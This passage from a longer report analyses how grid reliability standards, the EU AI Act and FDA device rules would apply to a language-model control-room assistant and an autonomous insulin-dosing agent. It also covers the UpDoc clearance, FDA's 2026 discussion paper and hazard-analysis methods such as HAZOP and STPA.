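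The comparison fails when the assistant acts alone. The company could still satisfy PER-003 by having a certified operator at the desk, even if that person never looked at what the assistant did. The standard lists positions, names, certificates and work schedules as evidence, none of which would show how closely anyone supervised the assistant.

PER-003 also leaves out the people who maintain the software. FERC's *North American Electric Reliability Corporation; Order Approving Reliability Standard* (2014) recounts that the Commission had told NERC to consider mandatory training for staff who support energy management systems, the programs control rooms use to monitor and analyse the grid. The 2003 blackout is a good argument for such training, since FirstEnergy's computer staff restarted a server without asking whether the alarms had come back. Anyone who edits the assistant's instructions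 or changes its tools could affect what operators see at least as much as those staff can.

### Software without an integrity level

None of these four standards assigns a safety integrity level to energy management software, limits how often it may fail, or requires anyone outside the company to approve it before use. TOP-001 requires backup routes for the data links into the control centre. The company must test them every 90 days and start repairs within two hours if a test fails. TOP-001 has no equivalent requirement for the programs that analyse the data.

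A US utility could therefore introduce the assistant without NERC or FERC approval under these standards. NERC's cybersecurity standards address a different risk, though they would restrict where the model runs and what it can connect to.

There are good reasons to regulate this way. Every network is different, companies can improve their tools without waiting for a regulator, and a certified operator is supposed to cope when a tool fails. A failure rate for the whole set of programs would also be hard to define, because a wrong number on a screen is only dangerous in some situations. But the approach relies on operators noticing when a tool has failed, which they often won't with a language model. It also lets a company discover that its software was inadequate only after a limit has been exceeded.

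### What NERC has done about AI

In November 2024 NERC published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations. The paper includes a survey of the industry and states that the operator should have the final input. It is guidance and adds no requirement to any standard.

"Final input" fits an assistant that recommends actions or acts after approval, and rules out one that acts alone. It is less clear whether the phrase covers an assistant that acts unless the operator vetoes the action. An operator who was on the telephone while the five minutes for a veto ran out has given no input, although the utility could say that the opportunity was enough. The phrase also gives an auditor no standard for how much the operator must have understood before giving final input.

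NERC had sounded more ambitious seven months earlier in its comments to the Department of Energy, which listed possible uses that included controlling voltage and frequency, restoring the grid after an outage and adapting the settings of protective equipment. It also suggested that AI tools could let less experienced operators do the work of senior ones. That might relieve a shortage of skilled staff, but it would also leave the final decision to people less able to spot bad advice. NERC called these views preliminary and disclosed in a footnote that AI had generated some of the information behind the list.

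Most of NERC's formal work on AI since then has concerned data centres as users of electricity. NERC's *Level 3 Alert Essential Actions to Industry* (2026) is a request for its board to approve an alert about computing loads for publication on 4 May 2026. According to Texas RE's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline*, NERC planned to develop standards on large loads and file them with FERC by the end of the year. RTO Insider's *NERC ‘Leaning into AI’ for Online Assistance* (2025) reports that NERC has also been considering AI for its own work.

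Neither NERC nor FERC appears to have proposed a reliability standard for AI as a control-room tool, but the regional bodies have offered advice. Dziho calls AI "a tool and not a replacement for engineers or operators", recommends that humans review its suggestions, and advises companies to fit it into NERC's existing frameworks. This advice is sensible while no AI standard exists, though those frameworks have the gaps described above.

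### What control rooms use in 2026

Grid operators use machine learning mostly for forecasting. ERCOT, which manages about 90% of the electricity demand in Texas, has tools that forecast how much energy the state's batteries hold and how much power large flexible customers will draw. According to ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), these tools update every hour, and the shortest forecasts cover two hours in five-minute steps. ERCOT was also developing a detector for errors in market prices, because its rule-based checks could miss some problems for more than six months.

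The same document discusses language models only as a possibility. ERCOT suggests that they could read live measurements, interpret the state of the grid and recommend emergency actions, including cutting off customers' power. It also lists their weaknesses, such as limited training data from the power industry and a lack of adaptation to physical principles, and concludes that they are promising as supporting tools under expert oversight. The barriers it names to machine learning in general include incomplete data, staff without the right training and limits on cloud computing.

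The program closest to the control-room assistant is aLLarMa, from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation that works with utilities. An operator can ask it in plain English for the voltage alarms at a substation, or for "chattering" alarms, which switch on and off repeatedly. It returns a diagram, a table and an explanation written by the language model. EPRI's *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026) lists "basic suggested actions" among the latest additions, which moves the program towards recommending what operators should do.

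EPRI keeps the operational data separate from the language model and states that its safeguards "eliminate hallucinations". The separation should make invented table entries much less likely, but it seems unlikely to guarantee a correct explanation or suggested action, since a model can misread a correct table. The public version is a demonstration site, and EPRI presented the program as research and did not report its use in a working control room.

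A second EPRI program, Raphson, helps engineers with planning studies. It drafts a scope of work for the engineer to approve, sets up batches of simulations and writes the report. It has specialised agents for tasks such as checking protective relays, and EPRI lists updating settings among the relay agent's tasks. Raphson is used for planning and doesn't operate live breakers, but a wrong relay setting that reviewers missed could stay in the field for years. Under TR 5469 this would probably be usage level B1, AI that helps to develop a safety function.

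In 2025, California's grid operator, CAISO, announced a trial of Genie, a generative AI product from the software company OATI. Genie was to help with reports of equipment outages, which engineers had been reading one by one. All this suggests that language models are being demonstrated and tested for use in control rooms, where predictive models already do routine work.

### When the EU AI Act applies

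The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating critical infrastructure, including electricity supply. The Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure or malfunction endangers people or property.

The second half of that definition is broader than the usual language of functional safety. It could cover a supervisor at usage level C, which performs no safety function but can still cause harm. However, the Act's preamble describes the safety components of critical infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but that the infrastructure can function without. Its examples are water-pressure monitors and fire-alarm controls in computing centres.

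An assistant that proposes cutting off customers to prevent a collapse fits both descriptions. One that suggests cheaper generator settings probably falls outside the narrower one, even though bad advice could overload a line. The control-room assistant does both and also reclassifies alarms, so a utility would be wise to treat it as high-risk. The word "intended" leaves the developer some room to describe a product as an efficiency tool, so regulators will have to look at how control rooms use it.

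The Act exempts systems in this category that pose no significant risk, for example because they do only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. Sorting maintenance notes might qualify, but proposing which breaker to open would not, because the proposal is meant to influence the operator's decision.

### What the Act requires

Articles 9 to 15 contain the main technical requirements. The last column applies them to the assistant.

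| Article | Requirement | What it involves for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks throughout the system's life, and test against measures and thresholds set beforehand | Fixing an acceptable rate of unsafe proposals before testing starts |
| 10, data | Use relevant and representative data for training and testing | The utility can vouch for its own test cases, but rarely for the outside supplier's training data |
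| 11, documentation | Describe the design, testing and performance before the system goes into use | Recording the exact model version, instructions and tools |
| 12, records | Log events automatically | Keeping each proposal, the data behind it and the operator's response |
| 13, information for users | State the system's accuracy, limits and known risks | Giving operators an error rate for switching proposals, which nobody has an agreed way to measure |
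| 14, human oversight | Enable people to understand, disregard and stop the system, and to stay aware of over-reliance | Giving operators the time and information to reject a proposal |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an appropriate level of each and keep it | Showing that a reworded alarm does not change the advice |

These requirements go well beyond NERC's because they apply to the system before anything has gone wrong. But they contain no numbers. "Appropriate" accuracy could mean one wrong proposal in a hundred or one in a million, and the Act leaves it to the provider to justify the figure.

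The provider is whoever develops the system and supplies it, or puts it into service under its own name. A utility that builds an assistant for its own control room is therefore a provider and has to meet all seven articles. A utility that buys the assistant has fewer duties, which include assigning oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Providers of infrastructure systems assess their own compliance, and no outside body checks the design first. Companies that breach these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

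Since August 2025, the Act has required suppliers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on them, including utilities. The documentation describes what the model can and cannot do in general, which is useful background but not evidence of how it will handle switching operations on a particular grid.

### Standards and dates

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing harmonised standards to turn the Act's general duties into technical ones. Once the European Commission publishes the reference to a standard, a provider who follows that standard is presumed to meet the duties it covers. The work missed its original 2025 deadline, and important drafts were still unfinished when lawmakers negotiated changes to the Act in 2026.

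That delay was a main reason for the 2026 amendments, which moved the start of the high-risk duties for uses such as electricity supply from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The insulin agent follows a separate route through EU medical device law, and the high-risk duties for AI in such products apply from 2 August 2028.

A system already on the market before that date generally comes under these duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A utility that installs an assistant in 2027 could therefore avoid them for as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Replacing the language model would probably count as a significant change, and suppliers retire old models often enough that few assistants would stay exempt for long. But the rule gives a utility a reason to keep an old model when a safer one is available.

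### What the rules would have to add

NERC would first have to decide who the operator is when a model drafts or sends an instruction. The simplest rule would keep the present definition and state explicitly that an instruction binds its recipient only if a named, certified person has approved it and the message says whether software drafted it. The recipient should also have the right to query an instruction that looks mistaken, with a time limit so that questions do not stall an emergency response. The same rule should cover a utility's own breakers, where the words "its own actions" now allow a model to act without anyone's approval.

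If NERC allowed models to issue instructions by themselves, the utility would have to take on the responsibility that PER-003 now gives to the certified operator. It makes little sense to hold an operator ultimately responsible for an action that the company arranged for nobody to review. For models that act under supervision, the footnote on uncertified personnel could work if it mentioned software and defined "direct supervision" by what the operator does, since being present in the room is too weak a test.

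TOP-010 needs a requirement for the quality of advice, as well as for the data and analysis behind it. An assistant that handles alarms would need a monitor that checks its output, for example by sending test alarms through it and comparing the list it shows with the unfiltered list.

A certificate for the model is harder to design. An examination works for people partly because someone who can answer questions about voltage usually also has ordinary judgement, remembers yesterday's shift and knows when to call for help. A language model could pass the written part easily and still fail in ways no human candidate would, so its score would be weak evidence of how it behaves in the control room.

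A better substitute would be a permit that covers one version of the assistant, with its instructions and tools, for a stated list of actions on one network. To get the permit, the utility would run the assistant through many simulated shifts that cover the five areas in PER-003 and include rare emergencies and faulty data. FERC has already directed larger grid companies to use simulators in training their operators, so many of the facilities should already exist. The permit would lapse when the model, its tools or the network changed substantially, and the regional body could withdraw it after a serious error. The people who maintain the assistant would also need training, which would resolve the question FERC raised about support staff.

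In Europe, the most useful addition would be a harmonised standard that defines how to measure the accuracy of switching proposals and how accurate they must be for each type of action. The Commission would also need to clarify whether a supervisor that can cause harm but performs no safety function is a safety component. Until it does, two utilities could install the same assistant and reach opposite conclusions about whether Articles 9 to 15 apply.

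## Finding the rules that apply to a medical device

A US utility could install the control-room assistant without asking a regulator, but nobody may sell the insulin agent until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows it. FDA regulates software as a medical device when its maker intends it to treat a disease. US law exempts some programs that advise clinicians, but only if the clinician can independently check the basis for the advice. The insulin agent would not qualify, because it serves a patient and changes the settings itself.

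### Three routes to the US market

The FDA puts devices in class I (low risk), class II (moderate risk) or class III (high risk), and the class largely determines which route a maker takes to market.

- A 510(k), named after a section of the law, is for a device that resembles one already on the market, called the predicate. The maker has to show that both have the same intended use and that any differences in technology raise no different questions of safety or effectiveness. Many 510(k) applications contain no clinical trial.
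- A De Novo request is for a new type of device with low or moderate risk and no predicate. If FDA grants it, FDA also defines the new type and usually attaches special controls, which are requirements for every device of that type. Later makers can use the first device as their predicate.
- Premarket approval is for class III devices. The maker has to show that the device is safe and effective in its own right, usually with clinical trials.

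FDA already treats some automated insulin controllers as class II, so the agent's maker might try a 510(k) with one of them as the predicate. The maker would then have to argue that a component that reads a patient's messages, and may respond differently to the same message twice, raises no different safety questions from a fixed formula, and that argument would be hard to defend. In *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA applications, expects that an agent able to revise its clinical algorithm while running would raise different safety questions and might need more clinical evidence or a De Novo. A De Novo seems the most likely route, though FDA could demand premarket approval if it decided that special controls could not manage the risk.

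### What the general standards ask of software

Under ISO 14971, the risk standard, a maker lists the hazards of a device and estimates the probability and severity of harm from each. The maker compares each risk with its own criteria and reduces the ones that are too high, preferably by changing the design and only as a last resort by adding warnings. The standard sets no acceptable level of risk, and nothing in it excludes a language model. But the probability of harm is hard to estimate for the agent. A maker has years of failure data for a pump motor, but nobody has comparable data on how often the agent picks a bad setting, which depends partly on what patients write to it.

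IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, has three safety classes. Developers assume the software will fail when they assign a class, so they do not have to estimate how likely failure is.

| Software class | What a failure could lead to, after counting protection outside the software | Example in an insulin system |
|---|---|---|
| A | No unacceptable risk | Program that draws last month's glucose chart |
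| B | Injury that is not serious | Reminder to change a sensor |
| C | Death or serious injury | Program that sets the dose |

The insulin agent belongs in class C, unless something outside it, such as a separate dose limiter, reliably keeps its mistakes from causing serious harm. For class C software, developers write requirements, divide the program into units, design each unit in detail and test the units separately and together. They can do all of this for the ordinary code that fetches the glucose record, checks the model's answer and sends the new setting to the pump, but not for the model itself, because it has no units with a design that a reviewer could compare with a requirement.

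IEC 62304 also has a category called software of unknown provenance, for software that the maker did not develop under the standard, such as an operating system. The maker must state what it needs the software to do and review any known faults the supplier publishes. A language model formally fits this category, but nobody can verify a requirement like "choose a safe overnight dose" in the usual way, and a supplier can't list every message to which its model responds badly.

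### Guidance for closed-loop devices

A closed-loop device measures the patient and adjusts treatment by itself. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers ventilators, anaesthesia machines and automatic insulin delivery, among others. In this non-binding guidance, FDA recommends that makers follow ISO 14971 and IEC 60601-1-10, the international standard for developing this kind of controller.

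The insulin agent adds a second, slower control loop around the pump's own. An assessor would have to examine both loops together, because a setting that is safe with one pump algorithm could be dangerous with another.

Much of the guidance concerns variation between patients, and in the same patient over time. Illness, meals, other drugs and the time of day can change how much a dose of insulin lowers glucose. FDA asks makers to work out the range of this variation under normal and worst-case conditions, and to design the controller for it. An engineer can test a conventional algorithm by halving a simulated patient's sensitivity to insulin and checking that the controller still works properly. The same test can be run on the agent, but the agent also takes in the patient's messages, which have no range, and nobody can say which message would be the worst case.

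FDA asks makers to identify where a device bases decisions on less information than a clinician would use. A controller that uses only glucose readings has this weakness. The agent partly corrects it by also using the patient's messages, which can mention flu or a ten-kilometre run.

For sensors, FDA lists noise, poor accuracy, lost communication and delay as hazards to analyse. For example, lying on a glucose sensor can produce a falsely low reading. Conventional software can reject readings that change faster than glucose plausibly could. A language model could also use a note such as "slept on my sensor again" to identify a false low, but it might use the same note to dismiss a real one.

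When a closed-loop device detects a fault and stops, it moves into what FDA and IEC 60601-1-10 call a fallback mode. For an insulin system, this might be a fixed delivery rate that a clinician has approved. This only works if the device can detect the fault. Software can easily detect a lost sensor signal, but it can't tell an overnight rate that is 15% too high from any other setting, so the fallback would never start. For a language model, the maker would need to define faults by what other software can check, such as a rate change above a set size or a rate increase soon after a low glucose reading.

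The guidance also describes ways to test a controller without patients, including animal tests, entirely virtual tests and tests that connect the real hardware to a simulated patient. A simulated patient supplies glucose readings but not the messages a real patient would write. A maker could have a second language model write them, but the test would then cover only the kinds of messages that model produces.

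FDA does not intend the guidance to give specific recommendations on machine learning. The guidance advises makers who use machine learning in a control algorithm to discuss the design and test plan with the agency before applying. The insulin agent's maker can therefore propose a method but has no published standard to aim for.

### Special controls for automated glycemic controllers

In 2019 FDA created a device type called the interoperable automated glycemic controller when it granted a De Novo request for Control-IQ, an algorithm from the pump maker Tandem. The regulation, 21 CFR 862.1356, covers software that automatically calculates doses from glucose and other inputs and commands a connected pump to deliver them. A companion rule covers pumps built to take the controller's commands. The Tandem Mobi is one such pump, according to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination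 Decision Summary* for it. Both device types are class II.

These special controls are stricter than the guidance because they bind every device of the type. Makers must provide:

- clinical data that represent the intended patients and realistic situations
- a study of whether people can use the device safely
- specifications for the sensors and pumps that may connect to the controller
- evidence that treatment stays safe when a connection drops
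- an analysis that traces every hazard to a control that the maker has validated

The regulation doesn't prescribe or forbid any kind of algorithm. But data from a clinical trial describe the product only if it keeps behaving as it did in the trial. A fixed formula will do so by design, whereas an agent built on a language model might not, even if nobody replaces the model, because patients outside the trial will write things that its participants did not. The hazard analysis is similarly limited because the maker can trace only the hazards it has thought of.

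The maker could also argue that the agent is outside the definition, since it changes settings and leaves the doses to the pump's algorithm. FDA would probably treat the two as one controller, because the settings largely determine the doses. The regulation would be clearer if it stated that software must meet the same special controls when it changes a controller's settings without a person's approval.

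### What FDA cleared for UpDoc

The closest thing to a precedent is an app from UpDoc, a Californian company. FDA cleared it on 23 December 2025 (K253281), 85 days after receiving the 510(k) application. UpDoc (2026) announced the clearance on 25 June 2026 and called the app the first medical software to use patient-facing large language models.

UpDoc is an app for adults with type 2 diabetes who take insulin. According to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc, a clinician enters the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose target and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken by voice, text or connected meter, and receives instructions for the next dose. The app does not control an insulin pump.

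The predicate was d-Nav, an older program that also calculates insulin doses for people with type 2 diabetes. FDA reviewed both under a regulation for "predictive pulmonary-function value" calculators, which also covers drug-dose calculators. Innolitics points out that this regulation has no detailed list of special controls, unlike many regulations that began with a De Novo.

The documents attached to the clearance letter from FDA (2025) describe several limits on dosing:

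- By default, an adjustment can raise or lower the dose by at most 20%, unless the clinician sets another limit. A dose of 20 units could rise to 24.
- The clinician decides how often the dose can rise, which may be every 3 to 10 days depending on the insulin.
- The dose can fall every day, but repeated decreases trigger a review by the clinician.
- If the patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan does not cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

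UpDoc's cloud software has a Conversation Service, also called the UpDoc Agent, and a Clinical Service. FDA's documents state that the cloud software calculates the instructions from the clinician's settings, but they don't specify which service does this or mention a language model. They require any later change under the company's pre-authorised change plan to keep "deterministic insulin dosing logic", meaning that the same inputs always give the same dose. *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, describes a language model that handles the conversation and a locked algorithm that sets the dose. This reading is almost certainly right, because a language model that chose the dose would be hard to reconcile with the requirement.

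It is less clear whether FDA thinks it has cleared a language model. In September 2026 a spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that FDA had not yet authorised a device enabled by generative AI. UpDoc's announcement appears to contradict this. One possible explanation is that FDA counts only the dosing function as the AI-relevant part of the device and treats the conversation as a way to enter data. Another maker could therefore cite UpDoc as a predicate for a dose calculator that patients can talk to, but would have a weak case for citing it for a model that makes treatment decisions.

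### The clinical evidence

The 510(k) contained no clinical testing. UpDoc submitted software tests under IEC 62304, cybersecurity tests and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the app without dangerous errors. FDA accepted these because a 510(k) has to show that the device is equivalent to the predicate, and the dosing method closely resembled d-Nav's.

UpDoc's announcement also refers to a clinical trial that its founders led at Stanford. Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management*, randomly assigned 32 adults with type 2 diabetes to a voice application or usual care for eight weeks. Everyone knew which group they were in. The application asked about recent glucose readings and insulin use each day, then told the patient how much insulin to take under a plan that the patient's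 clinician had approved.

| Result after eight weeks | Voice application (16 people) | Usual care (16 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to the best dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |
| Reached the glucose goal | 13 people | 4 people |
| Change in average fasting glucose | Fell by 45.9 mg/dL | Rose by 23.0 mg/dL |
| Average number of dose adjustments | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Doses taken, according to patients' logs | 83% | 50% |
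| Episodes of mild low glucose | 11 | 10 |

These differences are large for such a small trial, probably because patients in usual care mostly had to wait for an appointment before their dose changed, while the application could change it every few days. The difference in doses taken is less convincing because it relies on logs, and people without the application may have taken insulin without recording it.

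The trial provides no evidence about language models, because the application Nayak and colleagues built on Amazon's Alexa followed fixed rules. The trial is also too small to show that serious harm is rare. Neither group had a severe episode of low glucose, but even if each patient had a one in ten chance of such an episode over eight weeks, a group of 16 would have none about 19% of the time. The trial also excluded people who use insulin pumps, so it is much stronger evidence for the dosing method in UpDoc's app than it would be for the insulin agent.

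### A language model without authority over the dose

In UpDoc, the clinician decides the treatment in advance, a dosing rule applies it, and the patient decides whether to inject. The language model doesn't set a target or choose a dose, and any number it invents while chatting should not affect the dosing rule. The model therefore has less authority than the control-room assistant, which suggests what to do.

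The model can still cause a wrong dose by recording the wrong facts. If a patient says "one eighteen" and the model logs 180, it has turned a reading inside a typical target range of 80 to 130 mg/dL into one well above it. One such error might have little effect, because the rule averages several readings, but a model that regularly misheard one patient's accent could push the dose up step by step. A missed symptom could matter at once. If the patient mentions feeling shaky and the model does not record it, the app does not lock, even though the lock itself works. A maker that follows UpDoc's design should test how accurately the model records symptoms as carefully as it tests the dosing rule.

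UpDoc's announcement describes agents that can "complete tasks autonomously" for clinicians and help with laboratory orders as well as medication. The clearance covers only insulin instructions under a clinician's plan. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, another law firm's analysis, predicts that clinical AI will probably remain a support tool, partly because state laws restrict who may practise medicine. The insulin agent would face those restrictions even if FDA authorised it.

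### FDA's discussion paper of August 2026

On 18 August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, under docket FDA-2026-N-7874, and invited comments until 19 October. The paper is not draft guidance and proposes no change in policy, according to the agency's web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. FDA leaves open whether it has the legal power to do everything the paper discusses.

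FDA's discussion paper classifies each function of a device by how independently it acts and how serious the consequences of relying on a wrong output would be. Independence ranges from providing information that does not direct anyone, through providing information that directs an action, to acting under a clinician's supervision and finally acting fully autonomously. For example, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), FDA considers suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy low risk but advising a patient how to adjust long-acting insulin high risk, even though the software only provides information.

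The insulin agent would be near the highest-risk corner, since it acts autonomously and a wrong setting can kill. FDA is also considering whether to rate software for patients as riskier than software for clinicians, because patients may be less able to judge an answer. The agency would assess whole conversations, since a chat that begins with general information can end by directing treatment, and it would still treat an instruction as an instruction if the software added "talk to your doctor."

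*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid's axes with the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971. They match only partly, because independence affects the chance that somebody stops a mistake but not how often the model makes one. An accurate agent and an inaccurate one could therefore have the same position on the grid. The grid is useful for deciding how much evidence to ask for, but the maker still has to estimate the probability of harm separately. Like TR 5469, the grid doesn't distinguish an action that waits for approval from one that proceeds unless someone objects.

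### The competency assessment

FDA reasons that software with open-ended inputs and outputs may have too many possible combinations to test. Medical schools and licensing boards likewise cannot test doctors on every patient they might meet. FDA is therefore considering a "competency-based" assessment, which would start with standard tests outside the clinic and then check the results in more realistic conditions. The maker would test the finished product, with its instructions and safeguards, because results for the underlying model alone would not show how the product performs.

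The standard tests would cover up to ten elements, depending on the product's use and risk. The examples on the right are illustrative and do not come from FDA.

| Element | Possible test for the insulin agent |
|---|---|
| Recognising danger | Over several messages, a patient with high glucose mentions vomiting, and the agent should direct them to urgent care |
| Staying within its role | A patient begs for a dose above the limit |
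| Knowing when to defer | Half the glucose record is missing, and the agent should leave the settings alone |
| Clinical knowledge | The patient starts taking a steroid, which raises glucose |
| Gathering information | Glucose keeps falling at night, and the agent should ask about exercise and alcohol |
| Working with quantities | A patient switches from mg/dL to mmol/L, which changes the numbers by a factor of 18 |
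| Communication | The agent explains a change to someone who reads poorly |
| Robustness | Testers reword the same note 100 times and compare the settings |
| Performance across groups | Testers repeat a case in several dialects |
| Conduct as an agent | The pump does not confirm a change, and the agent should find out why before trying again |

The more realistic checks range from running the product on past patients' data to a prospective clinical trial, which FDA might not require in every case. Shadow deployment, conversations with trained actors, and clinicians' review of real cases fall between the two. In shadow deployment, the software runs during real care but nobody acts on its output. This would suit the control-room assistant quite well, because engineers can often calculate what its proposed switching would have done. It is weaker for the insulin agent, because if the agent would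 have raised Monday's dose and nobody did, nobody can tell from Tuesday's glucose whether the increase would have been safe.

When a question has no single right answer, FDA suggests comparing the product with a panel of clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". DHInsights notes that it is unclear how this comparison would fit with legal liability when a patient is harmed. The comparison also hides the kind of error that matters most, because an agent could match the median clinician on average while making a few mistakes that almost no clinician would, such as confusing units.

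### Machines that monitor other machines

FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which has argued for this since 2024, thinks monitoring is better at finding failures nobody could have predicted. It also has a commercial interest, since lighter requirements before launch would help its clients. Lenz writes that FDA's device centre has offered similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them.

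For the insulin agent, the trade would produce evidence quickly but put patients at risk. If 10,000 people each had one adjustment a day and one adjustment in a thousand was wrong, about ten a day would be wrong. Monitoring could reveal the pattern within a week if somebody could recognise a wrong adjustment. Meanwhile, patients would bear the risk that a trial is meant to contain, probably with less supervision than trial participants get.

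Question 20 in the paper is whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of this monitoring. These agents would review a product's outputs after it goes on sale, which is not supervisory control despite their name. They could examine every adjustment, whereas clinicians would have time only for a sample. But if such an agent could also pause the product or restore earlier settings, it would have authority over treatment, and FDA would need to assess it as part of the device.

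FDA also asks whether products need extra testing if they carry out several steps by themselves, use outside tools or leave fewer chances for human review. The insulin agent does all three. One proposed test element is whether an agent stops for human approval before an irreversible action. A pump setting can be changed back, but insulin already delivered can't be removed, so the agent's maker and FDA could easily disagree about whether this element applies.

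### Reactions to the paper

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that they came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies, whose advice conflicted.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but asks FDA to refine them. The Chamber, a business federation, warns that a poorly calibrated framework could delay useful products and discourage investment. It also wants FDA to exclude from the framework any software that does not meet the legal definition of a device.

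Others want FDA to do more. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that standards for monitoring products on the market are too loose. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots even when companies do not market them for health. Elad Walach, who runs the medical AI company Aidoc, called specific guidance helpful but not critical.

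The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that FDA has not explained how much evidence each part of the grid would require or how the grid relates to device classes I to III. It adds that important guidance came only years after FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI. The insulin agent's maker may therefore have to negotiate evidence requirements with FDA case by case for some time.

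### Whether a competency test can replace a specification

A competency test can partly substitute for a specification. Experts can agree on good and bad responses to a few thousand patient messages, though not to every message a patient might send. A maker whose model passes a well-designed test has shown more about the model than one that has only documented its development process carefully.

But somebody has to decide what counts as passing. Lenz says that acceptance criteria should come from a product's design inputs, the written statement of what it has to do, and that FDA's paper does not discuss how to write design inputs for generative AI. Lenz thinks this question should arguably come before the question of how to assess the product. Suppose the agent picks a safe setting in 98% of test cases. FDA cannot tell from that figure whether to authorise the agent unless someone has already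 decided how many unsafe settings are tolerable and how unsafe they may be.

The comparison with doctors is also limited because a newly qualified doctor works under supervision for years, and different doctors tend to make different mistakes. Every patient who uses the insulin agent depends on the same model, so a weakness that the test missed could affect thousands of them in the same week, for example when a new drug changes how patients respond to insulin.

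A specification can also rule out an action completely, which a test cannot do because it only shows that the action did not happen during testing. It makes sense to use both. The maker can specify limits on what the agent may do, have ordinary software enforce them and test that software under IEC 62304. The maker can then use a competency test to assess the model's choices within those limits.

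UpDoc's limits are a good starting point, but the insulin agent would need tighter ones because it acts every day. If it could raise the dose by 20% each day, the dose would more than double in four days without breaking the limit. The agent's specification would need to limit the total change over a week, forbid increases for a set time after low glucose, state how much sensor data the agent needs before it may change anything, and name the settings to restore when the agent gives no valid answer.

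FDA could put such requirements into the special controls for a new device type, with a minimum score on the competency test and a maximum rate of dangerous errors. The limits on the device's settings would have to be tight enough that patients could tolerate any setting within them for a day, even a wrong one. If limits that tight would be too narrow to be useful for a particular group of patients, the agent should not be allowed to act alone for them, even with a good test score.

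## Analysing hazards and setting a target failure rate

NERC's standards and the EU AI Act leave the utility to decide how often the assistant may be wrong, and ISO 14971 leaves the same decision to the insulin agent's maker. In functional safety, engineers make this decision by listing the ways a system could hurt people, setting how often each may happen, and dividing that allowance among the safeguards. NERC's standards don't require a utility to use IEC 61508, a functional safety standard, but the standard's arithmetic works for any chain of safeguards.

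### A conventional hazard study

Process plants commonly use a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team of engineers and operators goes through the design section by section and applies guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "late" to each quantity. For a transmission line, "more current" might produce this entry:

- Cause: a parallel line trips on a hot afternoon.
- Consequence: the remaining line heats up, sags and touches a tree.
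- Safeguards: an overload alarm, and an operator who shifts generation elsewhere.

For the insulin pump, the team might consider "more insulin" and identify a motor that fails to stop as a possible cause, with the dose cap as a safeguard. Engineers can then draw a fault tree, which shows the combinations of failures that would cause an accident, and calculate the accident's probability from the failure rates of the parts.

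This works well when an accident starts with a broken part. The team can list "the assistant proposes the wrong switching action" as a cause in a fault tree, but can't break it down further, because the model has no parts with known failure rates. A HAZOP team can also overlook accidents in which every component works as designed but the decisions are wrong.

### A study that starts from control

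Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for accidents of that kind. It treats safety as a problem of control, and has four steps:

1. The team names the losses it wants to prevent, such as deaths, and the hazardous states that could lead to them, such as an overloaded line.
2. It draws every controller, human or automatic, with the commands it gives, the feedback it receives and its picture of the process.
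3. It asks when each command would be unsafe.
4. It looks for reasons why a controller would behave that way.

In the 2003 blackout, operators did not give the command to cut load around Cleveland because their alarms had gone silent, which left them with a false picture of the grid. A team using STPA would have had to ask what operators would believe if the alarms went silent.

STPA divides unsafe control actions into four kinds, which apply to a language-model supervisor as follows.

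| Kind of unsafe action | Control-room assistant | Insulin agent |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | A line is overloaded, and the assistant proposes nothing | The patient reports hard exercise, and the agent leaves the overnight insulin unchanged |
| Given when unsafe | Proposes opening a line while the parallel line is out for repair | Raises insulin because of a false high reading |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | Proposes the right load cut after the next line has tripped | Lowers insulin the morning after the exercise |
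| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Proposes restoring a generator's output before the overload has cleared | Keeps an increase made for an illness after the patient recovers |

The team turns each entry into a constraint. For example, the assistant must not propose opening a line if that would overload another. Engineers can often implement such a constraint in ordinary software as part of a gate, a separate check that a proposal must pass before anyone carries it out.

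A gate can do little about the first row, because it checks proposals and has nothing to check when the assistant makes none. It may also pass a late action that would have been right ten minutes earlier. Omissions therefore need their own safeguard, such as an overload alarm that works without the assistant. If operators start to take the assistant's silence to mean that all is well, adding the assistant could make the control room less safe even if every proposal it makes is correct.

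### Hazards that come with a language model

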